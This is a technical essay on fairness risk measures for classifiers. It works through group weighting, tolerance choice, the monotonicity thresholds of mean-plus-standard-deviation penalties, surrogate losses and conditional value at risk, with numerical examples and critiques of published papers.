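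Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by group size gives less protection to minorities, who often need it most. In their example, the predictor gives a favourable answer to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues is then 0.7 × p(1 − p), where p is the minority's share of the population. It is 0.063 for a 10% minority and 0.007 for a 1% minority, although the predictor treats the minority equally badly in both cases. On the Adult dataset, Foulds and colleagues found that the measure tended to rise with group size, so a small group would rarely determine the result. They note that one could drop the size factor, but would then lose the statistical guarantees. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) repeats the objection that the measure may not adequately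 protect small subgroups, even when they face high levels of unfairness.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the objection into a principle they call minimal justice. Under this principle, a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups with a history of discrimination. It does not require giving any group extra weight. Weighting by size violates the principle because it allows a group c times smaller to have a disparity c times larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection.

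They also argue that size weighting penalizes developers for collecting more data about a group. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developers collect more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the disparity becomes 0.14, although the model is no worse. (The paper misprints this as 0.014.) The developers would have had a better score without the extra data, even though it would probably have helped them serve the group better.

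The standard deviation has the same defect. With two groups and a fixed gap between their risks, raising the minority's share from 1% to 20% multiplies σ by four. But this objection is easier to answer than the one about minimal justice. The bank can take its weights from the population that the predictor will serve, and keep them fixed even if the makeup of the test data changes. Then collecting more data about a group improves the estimate of its risk without changing its weight.

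The statistical case for weighting groups by size is sound, but it concerns how much the bank can know about a small group, while minimal justice concerns how much that group should count. A single set of weights cannot settle both questions, and several researchers have separated them. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He replaces them with hypothesis tests that adapt to group size, and calculates the smallest disparity detectable in each group's data. If a group is too small for the test to detect anything, the auditor reports that instead of counting the group as fairly treated.

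Himmelreich and colleagues sketch another approach, which checks whether the model performs well enough for each group instead of comparing groups. If a model is right about a share m of the n people in a group, a margin of 1.64√(m(1 − m)/n) on either side allows for chance. A cautious auditor subtracts the margin from m, a lenient auditor adds it, and both require the result to reach a chosen minimum. If the model is right about nine people in a group of ten, the margin is 0.16, so the cautious figure is 0.74 and the lenient one exceeds 1. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy, the margin is under 0.02. The group's share of the population does not affect the margin. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the lenient version can reward a developer for not collecting data, although in their experiments on benchmark datasets the score generally rose as the data grew.

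Equal weights are therefore the better default when the bank compares a few groups, has specific reasons to protect them, and has enough data on each. With hundreds of combinations, many of them nearly empty, the equally weighted σ mostly measures noise. Weighting by population share is then more stable, but the bank shouldn't present the result as a guarantee to every group.

### Choosing ε

The tolerance ε is in the same units as the loss. With the zero-one loss, ε = 0.02 means two percentage points of error rate. If each mistake costs the bank $2,000, that tolerance is $40 per applicant. So ε has to be rescaled whenever the loss is. The bank that counted a default as 5 and a wrongful refusal as 1 could count them as 1 and 0.2 instead. Its ranking of predictors would stay the same, but every σ would be a fifth as large, so an unchanged ε would be five times as lenient. WHO advises against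 using measures of this kind to compare indicators that have different units. For the same reason, a tolerance for error rates is no guide to a suitable tolerance for squared errors or dollars.

The tolerance also has to be chosen relative to the average risk. If two equally weighted groups have an average error rate of 1%, the gap between them is largest when one group has all the errors. The gap is then two percentage points and σ is 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.02 would pass every predictor with that average error rate.

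A bank can avoid choosing ε arbitrarily by first deciding the largest gap in risk, Δ, that it would be willing to defend to the members of the smallest group. For two groups, ε is then Δ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the smaller group's share of applicants. If the bank would accept a gap of 0.05, ε is 0.02 when the smaller group is 20% of applicants and about 0.005 when it is 1%.

With more groups, the bound on the gap between two groups gives ε = Δ/√(1/p_s + 1/p_t), where p_s and p_t are the two smallest weights. Suppose four groups make up 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% of the applicants, and Δ is again 0.05. With population shares as weights, ε has to be 0.0045. This protects the smallest group, but it also forces the risks of the two largest groups to within about 0.01 of each other, far stricter than the bank intended. A larger ε chosen to suit the large groups would let the gap between the small ones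 exceed Δ. With equal weights, ε is 0.05/√8, or about 0.018, and the maximum gap is the same for every pair of groups.

Even then, the tolerance is conservative because it is set for the worst arrangement of risks, with one group at the top, one at the bottom and the other two midway. If two of the four groups had a risk of 0.10 and two had 0.15, no gap would exceed 0.05, but σ would be 0.025 and the predictor would fail. A bank concerned mainly with the largest gap should also check the gaps directly.

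## Is average risk plus a standard-deviation penalty a sound training objective?

Definition 3 gives the bank a test for a finished predictor. To train one, an algorithm needs a single number to minimise, and Williamson and Menon get it by adding a penalty for spread to the average risk:

E(L) + λσ(L)

The positive constant λ sets how much weight σ gets relative to average risk. At λ = 2, the bank would accept up to 0.02 more average risk to cut σ by 0.01. Because σ is in the same units as the risks, λ has no units and can stay the same when the bank rescales its loss. The objective behaves well when λ is small, but above a threshold that depends on the group weights, raising a group's risk can lower the objective.

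### Two groups with equal weights

With two equally weighted groups, σ is half the gap, so the objective is the average risk plus (λ/2) times the gap. Writing L_high for the higher of the two risks and L_low for the lower gives

½(L_high + L_low) + (λ/2)(L_high − L_low) = ((1 + λ)/2) L_high + ((1 − λ)/2) L_low

At λ = 0.5, the worse-served group counts for 75% of the score and the better-served group for 25%. At λ = 1, the score equals L_high, the worst-group risk. For the bank, this is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, the error rate in group 1. Above λ = 1, the weight on the better-served group is negative.

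A penalty does much the same work as a limit on σ. Any predictor that minimises the penalised objective also has the lowest average risk among all predictors with no more spread than its own, because a rival with a lower average and no more spread would have a lower score. But for some limits, no value of λ leads to the best predictor. Suppose the bank has three to choose from:

| Predictor | Group risks | Average risk | σ |
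|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.095 and 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

If the limit on σ is 0.03, B is the best choice. But the penalty never selects B, because A scores better than B whenever λ is below 0.83, and C scores better than B whenever λ is above 0.5. The bank could do better than B by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C, which gives an average risk of 0.12 with the same σ of 0.03. A bank that finds it unacceptable to decide loans partly by coin toss needs to limit σ directly instead of penalizing it.

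### Seven axioms

Williamson and Menon also ask which ways of combining the group risks into one score are sensible. They borrow most of their answer from mathematical finance, and call a score a "fairness risk measure" only if it satisfies seven axioms.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F1, convexity | Blending two sets of group risks gives a score no higher than the same blend of their two scores |
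| F2, positive homogeneity | Doubling every risk doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor |
| F3, monotonicity | The score never falls when some group's risk rises and no group's risk falls |
| F4, lower semicontinuity | If sets of risks that score at most C approach a limit, the limit also scores at most C |
| F5, translation invariance | Adding a constant to every risk adds the same constant to the score |
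| F6, aversity | The score is higher than the average risk unless all the risks are equal |
| F7, law invariance | The score depends on the risks and their weights, not on which group is which |

They give two reasons for requiring convexity. First, convexity and positive homogeneity together imply that the score of a sum is at most the sum of the scores. If that failed, they argue, someone could lower the score just by splitting people into finer groups. Second, an algorithm can get stuck far from the best solution when the objective isn't convex. If the score satisfies F1 and F3, and each group's risk is a convex function of the predictor, then the whole training objective is convex.

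Monotonicity is also intuitive, since a score should not go up when every group is better off. Aversity makes the score a measure of fairness, because without it the score would not penalise some departures from equal risks. Positive homogeneity means that the best predictor is the same whether the bank counts losses in dollars or cents, although Williamson and Menon regard it as desirable rather than essential. Translation invariance is justified because adding the same amount to everybody's loss doesn't change how unfair a predictor is. F4 is a technical condition that avoids problems with limits.

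### The mistake in Remark 9

Remark 9 of their paper states that the standard-deviation objective violates F1 and is therefore not a fairness risk measure, though Williamson and Menon add that this need not rule out its use. In fact, the objective satisfies F1 for every λ. Let X and Y be two sets of risks for the same groups, with the same weights. Then

σ²(X + Y) = σ²(X) + 2Cov(X, Y) + σ²(Y) ≤ (σ(X) + σ(Y))²

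because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never more than the product of the two standard deviations. Taking square roots gives the triangle inequality, σ(X + Y) ≤ σ(X) + σ(Y). For a blend in which Y has a share t between 0 and 1, it becomes

σ((1 − t)X + tY) ≤ (1 − t)σ(X) + tσ(Y)

The average risk of the blend equals the blend of the average risks. Adding λ times the inequality to this equation gives F1 for any group weights and any number of groups.

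A bank can blend two predictors by tossing a coin to choose which one to use. If one predictor has risks of 0.10 and 0.20 on two equally weighted groups, and the other has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, each has a σ of 0.05. The coin toss gives both groups a risk of 0.15, so σ is zero.

Finance researchers also describe the average plus λσ as convex but not monotonic. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, use it as their opening example of a "regular" measure of risk, a class that requires convexity and aversity, and list it among the examples that are not monotonic. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*, also call it convex but not monotonic, and explain that the definition of "regular" omits monotonicity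 specifically to admit this long-established measure. "F1" in Remark 9 may be a slip for "F3".

Even if F3 replaced F1, the remark would be too general. With two equally weighted groups and λ = 1, the objective equals the worst-group risk, which satisfies all seven axioms. Whether monotonicity fails depends on λ and the weights.

### When the score rewards harm

With λ = 2 and equal weights, the score is 1.5 L_high − 0.5 L_low. The bank's risks of 0.10 and 0.20 score 0.25. If the bank makes its predictions for group 0 worse until both risks are 0.20, the score improves to 0.20, even though group 1's risk is unchanged. A predictor with risks of 0.20 and 0.21 is worse for *both* groups than the original but still scores better, at 0.215.

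To find out when this can happen, suppose that the risk of group s rises by a tiny amount. The average risk μ rises p_s times as fast. The variance is the average squared risk minus μ², so it changes at the rate 2p_s L_s − 2μp_s, or 2p_s d_s, where d_s = L_s − μ is again the group's distance from the average. Dividing by 2σ gives the rate for σ itself, p_s d_s/σ. The score therefore changes at the rate

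p_s(1 + λd_s/σ)

This is negative when the group's risk is more than σ/λ below the average. But a group cannot be arbitrarily far below the average. The bound from the previous section says that the distance is at most σ√((1 − p_s)/p_s), and a group reaches this bound when all the others have equal risks. The objective is therefore monotonic exactly when λ√((1 − p_s)/p_s) ≤ 1 for every group. The smallest group sets the strictest condition:

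λ ≤ √(p_min/(1 − p_min))

With K equally weighted groups, the threshold is 1/√(K − 1), which is 1 for two groups and 1/3 for ten. It is also 1/3 for two groups weighted by population share when the smaller group is 10% of the population.

| Weight of the smaller of two groups | Largest λ that never rewards harm | Largest λ that never rewards harm while the smaller group has the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
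| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

The right-hand column is included because the threshold guards against a case that may not arise. A large λ is most likely to harm a small group with a *low* risk, because making predictions worse for a few well-served people barely raises the average but closes the whole gap. If the small group is badly served, as in the bank's case, closing the gap by harming the majority raises the average a great deal. With population shares, the bank could therefore use any λ up to 2 as long as group 1 still has the higher error rate. Training may reverse that order, though, so only the lower threshold is safe to choose in advance.

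The rule is easier to remember in terms of the gap. If the penalty is c times the gap between two groups, raising the better-served group's risk by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01c and raises the average risk by 0.01 times that group's weight. Either group could be the better-served one, so the objective is monotonic when c is at most the smaller weight. With the penalty (λ/2) × gap from Example 5 and groups weighted by population share, a 10% minority requires λ/2 ≤ 0.1, or λ ≤ 0.2.

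A more general result leads to the same threshold. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the average plus a regular deviation measure is monotonic if and only if the deviation is never more than the distance from the average to the maximum. The idea goes back to *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2006), which calls the property "lower range dominance". Williamson and Menon quote the condition in their Theorem 13. With two groups, σ is √(p(1 − p)) times the gap, and the distance from the average to the maximum is the gap times the weight of the better-served group. Applying the condition to λσ gives the limits in the table.

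The condition also reveals an error in the 2011 paper. According to its Scaling Theorem, multiplying the deviation part of a monotonic measure by any positive λ keeps the measure monotonic. The worst-group risk is monotonic, and for two equally weighted groups its deviation part is σ. Doubling that part gives the score with λ = 2, which can fall when a group's risk rises. The theorem's monotonicity claim holds in general only for λ up to 1. Williamson and Menon are right that one can absorb λ into the deviation measure and treat the product as a new measure, but the new measure has to be tested again for monotonicity.

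For a continuous attribute such as income, no positive λ is safe. The threshold shrinks to zero with a group's share of the population, and a group of people with similar incomes can be arbitrarily small.

### What happens during training

An algorithm searches over predictors, so the score needs to be convex in the predictor, and convexity in the group risks does not guarantee this. Suppose each group's risk is a convex function of the predictor, and consider a predictor halfway between two others. Each group's risk at the halfway point is at most the average of its risks at the two ends. If the score is monotonic, the score at the halfway point is therefore at most the score for those averaged risks, which by F1 is at most the average of the two end scores. Without monotonicity the argument fails, because a group's risk at the halfway point may be below the average, and that lower risk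 may raise the score.

A toy example makes the failure visible. Let the predictor be a single number f, with L_0 = f² and L_1 = 1. Nothing the algorithm does can help group 1, and group 0 is best off at f = 0. With equal weights and λ = 1, the score is the larger of f² and 1. It is flat between −1 and 1 and rises outside that range, so it is convex. With λ = 2, the score between −1 and 1 is

1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × f² = 1.5 − 0.5f²

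The objective is 1 at f = −1 and f = 1 but 1.5 at their midpoint, f = 0, so it isn't convex. The best point for group 0, f = 0, is now a local maximum. An algorithm that moves downhill from f = 0.1 ends at f = 1, and one that starts at f = −0.1 ends at f = −1. At both endpoints, group 0 has the same risk as group 1.

Setting λ exactly at the threshold also has a drawback. At λ = 1, every f between −1 and 1 has the same score, so training may stop at f = 0.9, where group 0 has a risk of 0.81 that could have been avoided without raising any other group's risk. A λ below the threshold removes the tie. At λ = 0.5, for example, the score is 0.75 + 0.25f² in this range, and f = 0 is the unique minimum.

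A bank that requires nearly equal group risks may be unable to achieve them with any safe λ. In the toy example, every λ below 1 leaves the gap at its maximum. A strict limit on σ would close the gap, but only by harming group 0, and whether that is ever justified is a moral question, not an optimisation question.

If the bank randomises among a fixed set of predictors and the algorithm chooses the probabilities, the objective is convex in those probabilities at any λ, even with the zero-one loss. This is because the group risks are linear in the probabilities. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a regular measure of risk generally needs monotonicity to preserve convexity, but not when the quantities it combines are linear in whatever the algorithm controls. The algorithm will therefore reliably find the minimum, although the objective can still reward harm.

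### Penalties that stay monotonic

Recent work in mathematical finance offers a way to keep the penalty and avoid rewarding harm. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, study scores of the form

average + g(D)

where D is a deviation measure and g is a function that turns spread into a penalty. They scale D so that the average plus D is only just monotonic, which for two equally weighted groups means using σ itself, and for a 10% minority means using σ/3. The score is then monotonic whenever g is non-decreasing and never rises faster than D. To see why, suppose some risks rise and D falls as a result. The average plus D cannot have fallen, so the average rose by at least as much as D fell, and g(D) fell by no more than D did.

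This lets a bank build in a tolerance. With two equally weighted groups, suppose the penalty is zero up to σ = 0.02 and equals the excess above that. The bank's predictor, with group risks (0.10, 0.20), then scores 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. Worsening the predictions for group 0 until both risks are 0.20 raises the score to 0.20, so harming that group no longer improves the score. Because this penalty g is convex, the score is convex too. A hard limit corresponds to a penalty that jumps to infinity at ε, and the resulting score can't be monotonic, which is why ε-approximate fairness at ε = 0.03 rejects the risks (0.10, 0.20) and accepts (0.20, 0.20).

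A penalty that ignores differences below a threshold violates aversity, which requires every difference to be penalized. Grechuk and colleagues relax aversity and the related axioms because the original versions excluded some useful error measures in machine learning that also ignore errors below a threshold.

Han and colleagues also prove a limit on such repairs. For random quantities that can take a value with any probability, however small, they show that a score built from the average and a deviation measure can be monotonic only if some positive multiple of the deviation never exceeds the distance from the average to the maximum. The standard deviation does not meet this condition, because a small enough group with a low risk can make σ exceed that distance by any factor. So with a continuous attribute, a formula based on the average and σ can be monotonic only if it ignores σ. The problem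 does not arise with a fixed, finite list of groups, because the smallest group weight limits that factor.

### Researchers who want the harm

In another part of machine learning, the willingness to raise a low risk is a selling point. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, wanted models that keep working when conditions change. They trained on data from several "domains", such as different sources of images, and penalised differences between the domains' risks, in the hope that the model would drop any clue that was reliable in only some of them. Their main method, V-REx, penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. Apart from a rescaling of the constant β, its objective is

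average risk + βσ²

With two domains, a variance penalty with weight β rewards harm to the better-served domain whenever the gap in risk is larger than 1/β, so a gap of 0.10 causes this for any β above 10. Squaring also means that small gaps add very little to the penalty. Halving a gap of 0.02 reduces σ by 0.005 but σ² by only 0.000075, so a variance penalty tends to leave a small gap where a standard-deviation penalty would close it. Unlike λ, the weight on the standard deviation, β also has to change whenever the units of the loss change.

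A companion method, MM-REx, minimises the worst weighted average of the domain risks, where the weights add up to 1 but can be negative. With two domains and a minimum weight of −0.5, the worst case is 1.5 L_high − 0.5 L_low, which equals the objective at λ = 2. Krueger and colleagues note that their method corresponds to Williamson and Menon's absolute difference when there are two domains.

They tested the methods on images of handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Each digit was red or green. In the two training domains, green digits were high 80% and 90% of the time, but in the test domain only 10% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Minimising the worst-domain risk, the equivalent of λ = 1, did little better in the test, at 22.3%. V-REx's penalty was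 strong enough to sacrifice accuracy in the training domains, which fell to 71.5%, but this raised test accuracy to 68.7%. A model that used shape alone could reach 75% at best.

The advantage disappeared when Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks, and chose their settings without using the test domain. On coloured digits, V-REx scored 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%. On three other datasets, V-REx was between 0.8 points worse and 0.5 points better. Even a clear success would not transfer well to fairness. Nobody suffers if accuracy falls in a training domain, because the domain is only a means to a model that works elsewhere, whereas the bank will go on to serve the people in its groups. Krueger and colleagues also warn that their method cannot distinguish a domain the model has neglected from one whose outcomes are inherently noisy, and so can force equally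 bad predictions everywhere.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replaced the variance with the standard deviation, which gives Williamson and Menon's objective with equal weights. They interpreted λ as the furthest an adversary may move the group weights from equality. The weights must still add up to 1, but they may be negative. The average risk plus λσ is then the highest average risk the adversary can produce. To produce it, the adversary gives group s the weight p_s(1 + λd_s/σ), which is also the rate at which the score changes with that group's risk. For the bank at λ = 2, these weights are 1.5 and −0.5. When λ is at or below the monotonicity threshold, the adversary's weights are never negative, so the score is a worst case over possible populations with a different mix of groups.

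### The loss used in training

The argument so far assumes that the algorithm can directly minimize the loss the bank cares about. It usually can't if that is the zero-one loss, because most small changes to a predictor leave its error rate unchanged and others make it jump, so there is no gradual improvement for the algorithm to follow. In practice, people train with a smoother substitute, called a *surrogate*. Many surrogates depend on the margin m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. For example, the hinge loss is 1 − m when m is below 1 and zero otherwise.

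Equal surrogate risks do not imply equal error rates. Suppose group 0 has four people, each with a margin of 0.5. The predictor classifies all of them correctly, and their average hinge loss is 0.5. Group 1 has three people with margins of 1 and one with a margin of −1. The predictor misclassifies one of the four, and the average hinge loss is again 0.5. The spread of the hinge risks is zero, but the error rates differ by 25 percentage points. The monotonicity guarantee has the same weakness because it covers only the surrogate risks.

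Another surrogate is the linear fairness loss used by Donini and colleagues, and before them by Zafar and colleagues. Williamson and Menon note that this linear loss is crucial for keeping both methods convex. They get convexity with other losses by using a different deviation measure, conditional value at risk. For a finite number of groups, they could also have kept σ and held λ within its threshold.

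A linear surrogate is especially easy to satisfy without being fair. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) found that linear versions of demographic parity and equality of opportunity do not depend on the predictor's intercept, the constant it adds to every score. Suppose eight applicants would all repay, and a bank approves anyone with a positive score. The four in group 0 have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the four in group 1 have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups have an average score of zero, so the linear gap is zero, but the bank refuses three quarters of group 0 and one quarter of group 1. Adding 2 to every score leaves one refusal, in group 1, and adding 4 leaves none, but the linear gap remains zero in both cases.

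The problem is worse with flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, varying the complexity of the model and the strictness of the linear constraint. For complex models, making the constraint stricter did not change the real gap in positive predictions. Such a model can satisfy the constraint by giving extreme scores to a few people, which moves the average score a lot but changes hardly any decisions. They also found little use for Donini and colleagues' bound on the difference between the real and the linear gap, because one can check its condition only after training, when one can calculate the real gap directly.

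Their own method drops the absolute value and penalises a convex approximation of the signed gap. Varying the size of the penalty moves the classifier from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that, under mild conditions, the real gap changes continuously with the size of the penalty, so it must be zero at some setting between the two extremes.

A surrogate loss is sometimes a reasonable guide to the error rate. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), a paper on minimising the worst-group risk, reports an experiment that used data from a Portuguese bank to predict which customers would open a term deposit. The trade-off between overall and worst-group risk had a similar shape whether measured by the logarithmic loss used in training or by the error rate. This result comes from one dataset, and agreement in shape is weaker than agreement in the size of a gap.

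Later papers have tried to bring the surrogate closer to the real quantity. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) derives a convex approximation of the fairness term that is tighter than Zafar and colleagues' proxies. In one illustration, the proxies led to a model close to the trivial one that ignores its inputs, which is perfectly fair but useless, while the tighter approximation balanced fairness and accuracy better. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) gives up convexity for a closer fit. Its experiments set a limit on disparate impact and compared it with the level the trained models reached. Models trained with a smoothed step function as the surrogate almost met the limit, but those trained with a sigmoid, a gentler S-shaped curve, missed it by a wide margin. When the limits were tight, rescaling the surrogates brought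 the models' disparate impact much closer to the limit.

The choice of λ does not guarantee particular error rates, but the bank can tune it. It can train a predictor for each of several values of λ below the threshold, measure each predictor's two real error rates on applicants held out of training, and use those rates to choose a predictor.

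## How does the standard deviation compare with other measures of spread?

With two equally weighted groups, most common deviation measures are a fixed multiple of the gap between the groups' risks, so the choice of measure hardly matters. With three or more groups, different measures can rank predictors differently by fairness. A weakness of the standard deviation is that it gives the same value whether one group's risk is unusually high or unusually low by the same amount.

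### Five alternatives

All the averages below use the group weights, and μ is the average risk.

| Measure | Calculation | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest group risk minus the lowest | The two extreme groups |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from μ, ignoring the sign | Every group, in proportion to its distance |
| Upper semideviation | Square the distances of the groups above μ, count the others as zero, average, and take the square root | Groups with above-average risk |
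| Coefficient of variation | σ divided by μ | Spread relative to the average risk |
| CVaR deviation | Average risk of the worst-served (1 − α) share, minus μ | The worst-served groups, with α setting how many |

The range depends only on the highest and lowest group risks, so changes in the risks between them don't affect it. It also doesn't depend on group weights, so a group of ten people can determine it as easily as a group of ten thousand.

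The mean absolute deviation is never larger than σ, because squaring gives extra weight to large distances. With two groups, the mean absolute deviation equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap. For a 1% minority and a gap of 0.10, that is about 0.002, while σ is about 0.01. If a bank switched from σ to the mean absolute deviation and kept the same tolerance and population shares, it would therefore protect this minority even less.

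The upper semideviation is the square root of the part of the variance that comes from groups with above-average risk. Its square and the square of the lower semideviation add up to σ².

The coefficient of variation depends on whether the bank counts mistakes or successes, although its lack of units makes it appealing for comparing different losses. Error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, equally weighted, have a coefficient of 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. The same predictor's accuracies, 0.90 and 0.80, have a coefficient of 0.05/0.85 = 0.06. The standard deviation is 0.05 in both cases. The coefficient for the error rates also rises to 0.50 if both rates fall by 0.05, even though both groups gain equally.

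### Ten groups in three patterns

Suppose a bank compares ten equally weighted groups under three predictors. Under each predictor, the group risks have an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

- Pattern A: five groups at 0.10 and five at 0.20
- Pattern B: nine groups at 0.133 and one at 0.30
- Pattern C: nine groups at 0.167 and one at 0

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
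| Range | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Upper semideviation | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| CVaR deviation, α = 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.017 |

Most people would want to know whether they had B or C, because in B the predictor fails one group badly, while in C it never errs on one group and serves the other nine equally. The standard deviation, range, mean absolute deviation and coefficient of variation each have the same value in B and C, because they treat distances above and below the average alike. The upper semideviation is three times as large in B as in C, and the CVaR deviation is nine times as large.

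The range and the mean absolute deviation do distinguish A from the other two patterns. A is the fairest of the three by the range, since no two groups' risks are more than 0.10 apart, but the least fair by the mean absolute deviation, since every group's risk is 0.05 from the average.

The upper semideviation has to square the distances above μ to give one-sided information. An "order 1" version averages those distances without squaring them. Distances above and below the average balance exactly, so this version is always half the mean absolute deviation (0.025 in A and 0.015 in both B and C) and doesn't indicate whether the largest deviations are above or below the average.

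The same asymmetry matters in training. With ten equally weighted groups, the average plus λσ can fall when a group's risk rises if λ exceeds 1/3. This cannot happen if the penalty never exceeds the distance from the average to the maximum, a condition that limits λ to 0.1 for the range and about 0.56 for the mean absolute deviation. The upper semideviation and the CVaR deviation never exceed that distance, so any λ up to 1 is safe for any number of groups and any weights. A bank with small groups, or with a continuous attribute such as income, can therefore use either measure as a penalty in cases where using σ would require λ to be close to zero.

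### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the measure behind Williamson and Menon's own training method, is in finance the average loss in the worst cases. With α = 0.95, for example, a fund would average its losses over the worst 5% of days. Applied to fairness, it is the average risk of the worst-served groups:

CVaR_α(L) = E[L | L > q_α]

Here q_α is the α-quantile of the group risks, the level they stay at or below with probability α. Subtracting the average risk from CVaR gives the CVaR deviation, so minimising CVaR is the same as minimising the average risk plus this deviation. CVaR satisfies all seven axioms for every α between 0 and 1.

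The formula needs care when there are only a few groups. In pattern A with α = 0.9, the quantile is 0.20 and no group has a risk above it, so there is nothing to average. Williamson and Menon acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote. A second formula, which they take from Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids it:

CVaR_α(L) = min over ρ of { ρ + E[max(L − ρ, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The number ρ is a threshold. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also reduces the excess of every group above the threshold, so the second term falls at a rate equal to those groups' share divided by 1 − α. The two effects balance when that share equals 1 − α, which is where the quantile lies.

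For pattern B with α = 0.8, CVaR should average the risks of the two worst groups. If ρ = 0.20, only the worst group is above the threshold, and the expression is 0.20 + (0.1 × 0.10)/0.2 = 0.25. If ρ = 0.10, all ten groups are above it, and the expression is 0.10 + 0.05/0.2 = 0.35. The minimum is at ρ = 0.133, where the expression is 0.133 + (0.1 × 0.167)/0.2 = 0.217, the average of the two worst groups' risks, 0.30 and 0.133.

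For training, the formula removes the need to sort the groups. The algorithm adjusts the predictor f and the threshold ρ together. With n equally weighted groups it minimises

ρ + (1 / (n(1 − α))) × Σ max(L_s(f) − ρ, 0)

At any given ρ, the groups with risks below the threshold contribute nothing, so the algorithm works on the ones it currently serves worst.

As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the average risk. As it approaches 1, CVaR becomes the worst-group risk. Williamson and Menon connect the first limit with John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society by its average welfare (which here requires equal group weights), and the second with John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst off. With a finite number of groups, CVaR equals the worst-group risk before α reaches 1. For ten equally weighted groups, this happens at α = 0.9.

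Equation 24 in their paper mistakenly describes CVaR as the average of the nα largest of n group risks. Their own definition and limits imply that it should be the n(1 − α) largest. In pattern B with α = 0.9, the printed version would average the nine worst groups and give 0.152, barely more than the average risk, whereas the correct value is 0.30. They make the same mistake when they relate CVaR to an older method that minimises the average of the k largest individual losses.

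### Choosing α

The contrast between B and C in the table depends on the choice of α = 0.9. Other values order the patterns differently.

| α | CVaR deviation in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.017 |

At α = 0.2, CVaR averages the worst 80% of groups. The one badly served group in B is averaged with seven others, which dilutes its effect, and C scores as the most unequal pattern. B scores worse than C only when α is above 0.5, and worse than A only when α is above 0.75. A bank that wants to use CVaR to detect a single neglected group has to set α close to one minus that group's weight.

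If a group's weight is at least 1 − α, its risk exceeds the average by at most the CVaR deviation. With ten equal groups, α = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.02 on the CVaR deviation, no group can be more than 0.02 above the average. The same tolerance on σ would allow one group to be 0.06 above it.

The guarantee weakens for a smaller group, much as it does for σ. Suppose a bank uses population shares and α = 0.9, and a 1% minority has a risk 0.10 higher than everybody else's. The worst tenth of the population then contains the minority and nine times as many people from the majority. The CVaR deviation is 0.009, and σ is 0.00995. CVaR helps this minority only if the bank raises α towards 0.99 or gives the group more weight.

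A high α also has a drawback, because improvements outside the worst-served share do not affect the score. With α = 0.9, pattern B scores 0.30, and so does a predictor with one group at 0.30 and the other nine at 0.29, even though that predictor's average risk is nearly twice as high. The standard-deviation objective distinguishes the two, with values at λ = 1/3 of 0.167 for pattern B and 0.292 for the other predictor.

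### What Williamson and Menon tested

Their main experiments used a synthetic dataset with two features, taken from Donini and colleagues, and the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each dataset had two groups. They trained linear classifiers using a squared hinge loss and values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They compared these with an ordinary support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and the "fair-ERM" method of Donini and colleagues, which limits a linear loss gap. They repeated this on 100 random splits, training on 80% of the data and testing on 20%.

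As α rose, the classifiers became fairer but less accurate. Williamson and Menon also compared this trade-off with those of the other methods on a single split, and judged CVaR competitive with fair-ERM. They present this as an illustration of the approach and say more extensive experiments are needed.

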